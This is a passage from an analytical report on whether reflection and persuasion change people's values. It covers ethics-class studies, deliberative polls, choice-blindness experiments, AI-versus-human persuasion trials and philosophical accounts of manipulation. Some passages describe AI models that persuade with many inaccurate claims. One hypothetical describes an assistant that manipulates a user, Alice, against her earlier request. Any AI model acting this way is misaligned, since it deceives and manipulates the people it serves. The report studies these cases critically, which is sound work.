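Moral and political reflection usually involves new facts and other people's arguments as well as private thought. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion.

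Later that week, 43 percent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The questionnaire was anonymous, so students had less reason to answer in a way that would please a teacher. The researchers also had records of what some students bought on campus. The share of larger food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, and according to Faunalytics' summary, opinions and purchases again moved against meat.

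So a short period of study can change what people do as well as what they say. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose the topic partly because students' attitudes to it are unstable, according to Scientific American. The effect might therefore be smaller on a topic such as abortion. The experiments also don't show whether the students discovered a concern for animals that they already had or acquired a new one. In the repeat experiment, the students read an argument for vegetarianism, and half of them also watched footage from factory farms. Neither experiment had a group that studied the best case for eating meat. If such a group had become more comfortable with eating meat, the students would resemble the people who moved towards whichever argument about Savage's principle they read.

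Deliberative polls deal with this problem by presenting several sides. The organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for one called America in One Room. Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, describes how they read briefings that experts from both parties had checked, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. The topics were immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending, as Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

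Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 of 49 proposals. Afterwards they had moved closer on 22 of these, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount, according to Stanford News (2021). An article in Persuasion claims significant movement on all 26. Fishkin and colleagues describe the changes as large. But the parties may still disagree after moving closer, and a party's average can move a long way while many of its members keep the same views.

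The evidence is less clear on how long the changes lasted. Teaching material from PolicyEd, *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), describes the moderation of people's attitudes as a short-run effect and includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". The article in Persuasion reports that in the 2020 presidential election, participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy preferences they had after deliberating, and that the control group did not. Both could be true, because a vote is a single choice between candidates. Someone might vote differently because of the weekend and still return to her old opinion on most of the 49 proposals.

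If participants went back to a settled view, as Kiley and Vaisey's work suggests they would, it would be hard to argue that the weekend uncovered what they had thought all along. But they went home to the same friends and news programmes that had helped form their old views, and those may have changed their minds back.

We also don't know why the two parties moved closer. They may have uncovered values they shared, or they may have converged because everyone in Dallas read the same briefings, heard the same experts and spent a weekend being polite to opponents. A second gathering, with briefings written by different people, would show whether the result depended on the material. If both gatherings moved the parties closer but toward different positions, that would suggest the discussions had created at least part of the agreement.

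### People who reflect for a living

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups on pairs of hypothetical moral cases, including some like the runaway trolley. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. Philosophers have spent years thinking about moral questions, so if reflection uncovers settled views, theirs should be hard to disturb.

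The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. Philosophers who had seen the cases in one order were more likely to endorse it than those who had seen them in the other. They seem to have adjusted the principle to fit judgements they had made a few minutes earlier, which the order had also affected. People often recommend this kind of reasoning for making values more consistent, but here its outcome was path-dependent.

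Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether the order and wording of cases affect philosophers less when they take time to reflect. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or claimed expertise in it. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous) reports that later work has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

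This is good evidence that a person can be wrong about having a settled view, but it does not show that philosophers have no settled views. An order effect can appear even if only a minority change their answers. A philosopher who gives a different answer in a survey might also return to her usual position when she next writes about the question.

Whether philosophers converge over longer periods is harder to measure. David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed the profession. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report the answers of 931 philosophers to 30 questions in 2009, and *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* gives those of 1,785 philosophers to 100 questions. Some of the questions appeared in both:

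| Position | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56% | 62% |
| Diverting the trolley to save five people | 68% | 63% |
| Deontology (duties come first) | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism (only results matter) | 24% | 31% |
| Virtue ethics (character comes first) | 18% | 37% |

All three moral theories gained support in 2020, probably because philosophers could now accept more than one answer, but none had a majority in either year. Support for moral realism grew a little, while agreement about the trolley problem, one of the cases philosophers have discussed most, fell slightly. The 2020 survey also covered a wider group of philosophers, so differences of a few points may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

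The surveys show little sign of convergence, but they are a rough measure of it. Eleven years is short compared with the history of these disputes, and the organisers asked about questions that philosophers still argue over. Nobody surveys philosophers on whether slavery is permissible, because they no longer disagree about it. Philosophers may also disagree about moral theories while mostly agreeing about how to treat other people.

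### Longer and better reflection

Someone who thinks that reflection uncovers values can object that hardly any of this counts as reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions took about an hour, the ethics discussion took 50 minutes, and the deliberative poll lasted a weekend. Tiredness also affected some of the results. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that produced more conflicts, people left 33 percent of them unresolved the first time a rule came up and 65 percent the last time. Philosophers have more time to reflect, but they build careers by defending distinctive positions, which gives them a reason not to agree.

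This is a fair criticism of the evidence against convergence, but it doesn't show that better reflection would lead to convergence. So far, more reflection has mainly made individuals more consistent. In Benjamin and colleagues' first session, a typical student's inconsistencies fell from six to two. The number had risen partway back by the start of the second session, then fell to one by the end of that session. Each round of reconsidering made the students more consistent, but they did not come much closer to repeating their earlier choices.

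The objection can also make the view impossible to test. If a group thinks for a year and still disagrees, someone can always say that it needed two years or that its members were biased. To avoid this, whoever makes the objection has to say in advance what would count as good enough reflection, for example a certain number of months, access to the strongest arguments on each side and freedom from pressure to agree. A failure to converge under those conditions would then count against the view.

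A fair test could go as follows.

1. Choose some questions on which most people have firm views and others that few have considered, such as who should own minerals on the moon.
2. Assign people at random to begin with different wordings and to meet the arguments in different orders. Have supporters of each position write the arguments for it, and give some groups different authors.
3. Let people read and talk in separate small groups for several months, so that a forceful speaker can influence only her own group.
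4. Compare the groups at the end, then put the same questions to everyone again six months later.

Suppose that 70 percent of people who first see one wording of a question want private companies to own the moon's minerals, compared with 40 percent of those who first see another. If support in both groups is near 55 percent after reflection, no matter who wrote the arguments, and most people give the same answer six months later, reflection probably uncovered a view they already had. If the groups stay at 70 and 40 percent and people repeat their answers, the first wording created their views. If the groups end up alike but people keep switching sides, reflection has only removed the effect of the wording. The result could well differ between questions. Reflection might uncover a settled view about cruelty but create one about the moon.

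To test the stronger claim that people with different values would come to agree, researchers would also have to recruit people who initially disagree, for instance from different religions or countries, and see whether their views converge.

Any such test would have to be large. With 250 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about nine percentage points between groups with the same average views. Reducing that to three points would take more than 2,000 people in each group, all willing to spend months on the test.

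## How far others can shift a person's attitudes and values

Campaigners, advertisers and friends often push people towards a particular answer on purpose, which researchers who study reflection try not to do. Armstrong's argument depends on how far a capable agent could move people this way. People can also be influenced without noticing, as respondents in the poll about foreign journalists presumably were by the order of the questions. Psychologists have since found a stronger example, in which people defend the opposite of an opinion they gave a few minutes earlier.

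### Defending the opposite answer

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it. People looked at two photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected.

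People may only slightly prefer one stranger's face to another, so they might not care enough to notice the trick. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar one on the moral opinions of 160 people they met in a park.

1. A woman rates statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One of them is that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.
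2. She folds the first page over the back of the clipboard to answer the second. The statements on the first page are printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which sticks to the back of the clipboard and stays there.
3. When she turns back, the first page shows her own ratings beside a new set of statements, some of them reversed. One now says that the government should be permitted to monitor email.
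4. The experimenter asks her to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain her ratings.

Participants caught a little under half of the reversals, even counting people who only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one. Three raters read transcripts of participants' explanations without knowing the original answers and agreed that 53 percent of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

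People missed reversals of strong opinions as well as mild ones. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People caught reversals more often when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

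Failing to notice that a survey statement has been reversed doesn't prove that a participant had no opinion on it. Swapping "forbidden" and "permitted" changes only one word on a page she has already read, and the rating beside it is in her own handwriting. That rating is good evidence of what she answered, perhaps better than her memory of one answer among twelve. Participants who noticed a problem usually assumed that they had misread the question.

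It is harder to explain why she can then defend the answer so well. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had a strong gut feeling about surveillance, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers fits better. If she already has considerations on both sides, such as privacy and safety from terrorism, she can draw on one when she fills in the survey and on the other when the experimenter asks her to explain.

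### What remains after a week

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep opinions they have mistakenly defended as their own. In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university used a tablet to rate 12 policy proposals from 0 to 100. One proposal was to move control of schools from local authorities to the state. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone could correct an answer. Participants rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later, and only then learnt about the trick. A second experiment repeated this with 232 people.

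In both experiments, people accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows how far their later ratings moved towards the false answers they accepted, calculated from a statistical model that Strandberg and colleagues fitted to the combined data.

| What people had to do | Shift a few minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the answer | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
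| Confirm and explain it | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |

After a week, the ratings had moved partway back, but many people still took the side that the tablet had given them. In the second experiment, this was true of 47 percent of the altered answers they had accepted. Only 17 percent of ratings for unaltered answers changed sides over the same week.

These figures overstate the trick's effect because they leave out everyone who caught it. People who accepted an altered answer had been less confident about their original one, so their views may have been easier to move. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the trick moved ratings about 13 points after a few minutes and 5 after a week in the first experiment, and about 12 and 7 in the second.

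A similar problem affects the finding about explanations. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations (about 55 percent, compared with 45 percent), so those who still accepted a false answer may have had weaker views to begin with. When all the altered answers are included, having to explain them made no statistically significant difference. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests that people can talk themselves into a view. The idea is still plausible given a 1954 experiment, cited by Strandberg and colleagues, in which people who argued for an estimate became more likely to believe it.

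Even a shift that lasts a week may not mean that someone has a new conviction. She may only want to be consistent with her memory of having supported the proposal all along. How long a shift lasts may also depend on the topic. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) studied people's preferences between faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, a swap changed these preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

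### Votes and candidates

A person may care much more about which party governs than about control of schools. Before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested whether choice blindness could also change how people intended to vote. People filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Each person then explained some of the answers, and the experimenter totalled the survey to show which coalition the person agreed with more.

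Participants corrected only 22 percent of the secretly altered answers they discussed, and 92 percent accepted a total score that placed them on the opposite political side. On a 100-point scale, their voting intentions moved towards the other coalition by about 16 points on average, compared with 2 points in a control group of 47. One in ten switched sides, and another 19 percent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The paper's most quoted figure, that 48 percent were open to switching, is weaker evidence of a shift because it includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. The experimenters explained the trick straight away, so we don't know how long the new intentions would have lasted.

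Two later experiments also altered people's answers but did not change their overall choice. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, 56 people caught 40 percent of the altered answers they discussed, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their vote. If each person had a 10 percent chance of switching, as in Sweden, the chance that none of 50 people would switch is about half a percent. More than 3,000 people completed an online version, in which the treatment group was told that an algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed. In that group, 5 percent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

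In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked 122 people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, shortly before the 2016 election. For 69 of them, the experimenters moved some of the ratings towards the middle, so that nearly all 69 appeared to see the candidates as similar. These participants corrected 12 percent of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94 percent of them gave reasons for their apparent open-mindedness. But when they were then asked how competent each candidate was, they saw as large a gap between Clinton and Trump as the control group did.

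Loyalty to a candidate therefore seems harder to change than an answer about a trait or a policy. People's opinions of Trump in 2016 presumably rested on much more than 12 ratings, so changing a few ratings gave them little reason to reconsider. Loyalty to the Swedish coalitions may have been easier to change because the coalitions differed on exactly the policies in the survey. Argentine parties did not divide as neatly into left and right, and some Argentine participants said the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs.

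Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not correct the alteration. The researchers interpret this as unconscious detection of the change, which would mean that part of the original view survives. However, the online survey always moved altered answers close to the middle of the scale. Strandberg and colleagues found in their Swedish experiments that people tend to be less confident about moderate answers, so the drop in confidence may have nothing to do with the original view.

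### Persuasion by people and by AI

In a choice-blindness experiment, the experimenter offers no arguments, and people have to supply their own. Open persuasion does offer arguments, but studies that follow people over many years have found political attitudes to be very stable. According to Strandberg and colleagues, it was a political sensation when Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could change people's attitudes towards transgender people.

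*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of human persuader with AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

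| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without these limits | about 13.9 points |

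The experiment gave the experts a fair chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the positions they thought they could argue most persuasively, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained for another eight hours, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI.

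In another of these experiments, the AI also changed how much people gave to charity. People talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The sums were small and people had only just received the money, so the result may not carry over to larger donations.

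Typing to a stranger is also unlike much ordinary persuasion. A canvasser can't use her usual voice and manner in a text conversation, and a friend or family doctor might persuade people in ways no stranger could. The experiment shows that AI can beat skilled people at one common kind of persuasion, but not that it would beat someone who is talking face to face or whom the listener already knows.

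### More claims and less accuracy

The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by making the AI write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable factual claims in each conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the different kinds of persuader, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far people's views shifted.

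That last figure compares only 13 averages, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. The limits on the AI also changed both the length and the speed of its messages, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. If the number of claims does matter, there are at least three possible reasons. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

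If people judge a case by the number of facts offered for it, they are making a mistake that a persuader can exploit. A person who hears 37 facts in favour of a policy may conclude that the case for it is unusually strong, although an equally capable AI might have found 37 facts against it. A long list of arguments from a human opponent is ordinarily some evidence that she has thought about the subject, but it is much weaker evidence when the persuader can produce the list in a second.

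Participants were also bad at telling which claims were true. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less.

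So some of the attitude change in these experiments was probably not learning, at least in the sense of coming to know more, though some may have been, because people can reasonably change their minds when they hear good arguments. In the 2026 experiments, persuaders argued for positions that the debaters had selected as easy to defend, and the case for some of those positions may be strong. To show that a persuader can choose where people end up, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear one side or the other and find that both groups moved a long way towards the side they heard. The classes on meat ethics had the same limitation.

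### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their persuasion experiments. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up of the charity experiment, after about four and a half months, found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

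An average shift of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that about 6 people in 100 moved by 30 points and the rest returned to where they started. The second would matter more to someone worried about manipulation, because those few people would have changed their minds in any ordinary sense.

As with the deliberative poll in Dallas, people may have returned to a settled view, or their friends and usual newspapers may have changed their minds back. Some may never have changed their minds, and only given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness towards researchers should not last for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation for the 11 points that disappeared.

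These results concern short conversations. An AI system that someone consults every day could repeat its arguments whenever she began to forget them, which a canvasser who visits once cannot do. Studies of single conversations cannot show whether the effects would then add up or people would become bored or suspicious.

### Facts, opinions and values

A person's opinion of a policy depends on what she values and what she thinks the policy will do. Suppose a woman opposes a tax on sugary drinks because she believes it would not improve anyone's health. If an AI convinces her that it would, she may support the tax without any change in how much she values health. The persuaders in these experiments relied heavily on factual claims, so they may well have changed opinions mostly in this way. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, which does not show how much of the change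 came from new beliefs and how much from new values.

A persuader can lead someone to a choice that is wrong by her own values without saying anything false. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed around this possibility. One player, the target, has to choose between three policy proposals but knows only some of their effects. The persuader knows all the effects and decides which to reveal. In the simplified example below, the target cares equally about safety and public trust, and assumes that a proposal has only the effects she knows about.

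| Proposal | Effect on safety | Effect on public trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | Improves it (target doesn't know) | None |
| B | Improves it (target doesn't know) | Improves it (target doesn't know) |
| C | Improves it (target knows) | Reduces it (target doesn't know) |

At first the target prefers C, the only proposal she knows has a benefit. If she knew everything, she would prefer B. A persuader who wants her to choose A can tell her that A improves safety and that C reduces trust, and say nothing about B. She will then choose A, even though her values have not changed and everything the persuader told her is true.

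Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model. They first tested both on a computer program that responded only to relevant information. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. People did moderately well either way. In the last experiment, the targets were people acting on their own values, and the researchers measured changes in their real beliefs. o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and the difference was statistically significant when both could see the target's answers to some survey questions. Since o3 had been so poor at finding out what the program wanted, Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed through rhetoric, without planning around what is in the other person's mind.

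Persuaders can also change which of a person's values seem relevant. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which conservatives supported left-wing economic policies more when the arguments appealed to patriotism, family and tradition. The arguments only had to make these conservatives see the policies as a question about tradition, without making them care more about tradition than before.

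Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh looked for something similar on Change My View, an internet forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds can award a mark called a delta to the commenter who persuaded them. In the data, 91 percent of users never received one. The researchers used a language model to identify which of Schwartz's values each person expressed in each conversation. The values the two people expressed in their first messages did not predict whether the commenter received a delta. But when the values they expressed over the whole conversation were one standard deviation further apart, the odds of a delta were about 32 percent lower.

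Successful commenters may have gradually learned what the poster cared about and appealed to it. But the measure covers everything either person wrote, so the poster could equally have begun to express the commenter's values while being persuaded. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave both people more chances to mention the same values, and the analysis did not adjust for this. The study therefore shows that persuasion and shared values are associated, but not who adapted to whom. The measure also relies on a language model to identify the values expressed in the text, and these may differ from the values people hold.

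Commenters could persuade posters without departing from the values they usually expressed elsewhere, and they were slightly more successful with posters whose values resembled those. The second finding would be odd if persuasion mainly worked by replacing people's values.

A sceptic could argue from these findings and the long-term surveys that values barely move. In those surveys, most adults' broad values stayed fairly stable for years, despite all the advertising and campaigning they must have seen. Tricks with people's survey answers changed their views on particular policies but mostly did not change their choice of candidate, and the effects of even the best persuaders had largely disappeared after ten months. On this view, persuaders change what people believe and which considerations they have in mind, but leave their values much the same.

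Choice blindness offers some evidence against the sceptic. In the study in the park, half the participants rated general principles instead of current issues. One principle was that a society should put protecting its citizens' personal integrity above promoting their welfare, which is close to what this report calls a value. People caught 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, a difference that chance could explain. If principles were much more firmly fixed than opinions about current affairs, people should have caught more of the reversed principles. But abstract sentences are easy to misread, and the experimenters didn't check whether anyone still held the reversed principle afterwards.

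Better evidence would come from measuring people's broad values, their beliefs about the facts and their opinions of the policy before a persuasive conversation, soon after it and months later. If only the beliefs and opinions moved, the sceptic would be right that this kind of persuasion doesn't change values. If people also came to rank security above freedom, say, and still did so a year later, the persuader would have changed a value.

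Even if a person's values are hard to change, a persuader may still be able to shift their attitudes. Suppose a man has valued both privacy and safety for 20 years but has never decided how much of one he would give up for the other. A persuader may get him to support letting the government read everyone's email by talking only about terrorism, or to oppose it by talking only about blackmail. A survey of his values would show no change in either case.

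## Telling manipulation from acceptable influence

A persuader who talks to that man only about terrorism seems to take advantage of him. But a friend who tells him how criminals blackmailed her with stolen emails also draws his attention to just one of his values, and few people would object. Teaching, therapy and argument all change what people care about, often on purpose. A rule against influencing anyone's values would forbid all of them, and it would be impossible to follow because even the wording of a question can push people towards an answer.

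Some deliberate influences are acceptable and others are not, even when a person could not have escaped influence altogether. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients may be more likely to accept it if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. But that doesn't by itself justify choosing the description that leads to the decision she thinks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, compares this to a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

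### Four definitions

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which uses force or serious threats. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning is too narrow, because few manipulators switch off reasoning altogether. The definition fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes a woman buy a drink. But a recruiter who exaggerates the advantages of a job gives the applicant plenty to reason about. Widening the definition to every influence that isn't rational would include too much, such as dressing smartly for an interview or showing smokers a frightening photograph that tells them nothing new. An antidepressant can also change what a person wants without giving her reasons, yet a doctor who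 prescribes one to a willing and informed patient isn't manipulating her.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a rule of this kind in its list of values for AI systems. The rule allows influence through evidence, demonstration and good arguments, but not through "exploitation of psychological weaknesses". It clearly forbids fake reviews. It is harder to apply to an AI that persuades people with a long list of true facts, because the AI may be both offering evidence and exploiting people's trust in long lists.

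Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Under this definition, the glued survey page in the choice-blindness experiments is manipulation, and so is the surgeon's wording if her patient doesn't notice its effect. But the definition misses nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which needn't be hidden. For example, a teenager who nags his mother for a new phone doesn't hide what he is doing or why.

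In 1996 Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if she dwells on something that matters less to her choice. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello by filling him with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Guilt trips are also manipulative because the guilt is excessive, even though nobody hides anything.

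Nagging is still a problem for Noggle's account, because a mother who buys the phone to get some peace need not have any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 he extended the account to cover her, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That fits the mother if she still thinks the phone is a bad idea. But if she decides that a quiet house is worth buying the phone for, she seems to have made no mistake, even though her son nagged her into it.

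Noggle's account also needs a standard for each ideal. The standard for beliefs is truth, but it is harder to say how much fear of terrorism is appropriate. Some philosophers use the influencer's own opinion, which would mean that a fanatic who sincerely thinks everyone should be terrified isn't manipulating people by terrifying them. Others use an objective standard, which then has to be defined.

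Under the last definition, an influence is manipulative if the person influenced would reject it on learning how it worked. If a hotel website tells a customer that only one room is left, and she later learns that the company made this up, she will probably be angry. But a student probably won't mind learning that his teacher chose an example because it was vivid.

But people sometimes welcome manipulation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She may well be grateful when she finds out. He was probably justified, but he still manipulated her, and it would have been better to find another way to help. People can also reject influence that was fair. A proud man might disown an opinion when he realises he got it from his younger brother, even though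 his brother's argument was good.

Manipulation may not require intent. A program that tries different web pages and keeps whichever sells most could end up using false countdown clocks, even though nobody decided to trick the customers. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, this is manipulation only if somebody was trying to mislead them. Michael Klenk argues that influencing people is manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows them any reason to do what the influencer wants. On his view, a company that never checked how its program increased sales could be manipulating its customers.

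### Asking the person before or after

If a person's own judgment decides whether an influence is manipulative, the answer can depend on whether we ask her before or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learnt in training that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging good habits. So it soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

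We can't simply defer to the later Alice, because a capable manipulator can also make her approve of the change. A sect, for example, is unlikely to last long if its members resent how it recruited them. Explaining to Alice exactly what happened may not help either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an AI could influence its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they see covert tricks as legitimate persuasion. Her approval is good evidence that the influence was acceptable only if the same process could easily have left her disapproving.

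Deferring to the earlier self has the opposite fault, since it can prevent people from growing. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a man whose parents taught him to despise the people across the border might be appalled to hear that he will one day marry one of them.

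If a person's later self would approve of any change that worked, requiring both her earlier and later selves to approve adds almost nothing to requiring the earlier self's approval alone, and the earlier self can still veto any change.

We also can't find the answer by studying the two sets of preferences more closely. In a simple model by Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to like them, but afterwards he wants it always to show them, even if he loses interest. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. Now suppose Bob grew up in a sect and the system offers him ordinary history lessons, which he dreads beforehand and values afterwards. Every number in the model could stay the same, but most people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude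 from examples like this that we sometimes can't tell from the mathematical structure alone whose preferences should count.

### A pill that replaces preferences

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a more extreme case. He is married, close to his friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately remove all these desires and leave him wanting only things like television and mindless work. His new desires would be so easy to satisfy that he would be better satisfied over his whole life. The four definitions give different verdicts on the pill:

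| Manipulation is influence that... | Someone slips the pill into his coffee | He takes it knowing what it does |
|---|---|---|
| bypasses reasoning | Manipulation | Unclear, since he reasons about taking it but not about his new desires |
| stays hidden | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| aims to cause faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Only if his new desires are faulty | Only if his new desires are faulty |
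| he would reject | Yes if we ask him beforehand, no if we ask him afterwards | Not manipulation |

Most people would say it is wrong to slip him the pill because we should treat him as he wants to be treated. But he wants different things at different times. If only his present wishes count, we must ignore wishes he is certain to develop naturally, such as a young man's future wish to have saved for his retirement. If we count the wishes he would have over his life if we did nothing, we get a strange result when he is about to swallow the pill thinking it is a sweet. We would have little reason to warn him, because if left alone he will become a man who is glad he took it.

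Another reply is that the pill doesn't benefit him, because it replaces him with somebody else. That is plausible if the pill changes everything he cares about. But a pill could replace only his strongest desire and leave his memories, character and intelligence alone, and people fall in and out of love without becoming someone else.

Replacing a preference isn't always objectionable either. A woman terrified of flying might gladly take a pill that removed her fear, for reasons she already had, such as wanting to visit her sister abroad. Arneson could also choose his pill freely, though many of us would think he had made a terrible decision. That would be an objection to his new life, but it wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated him.

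### Acting badly by one's own reward function

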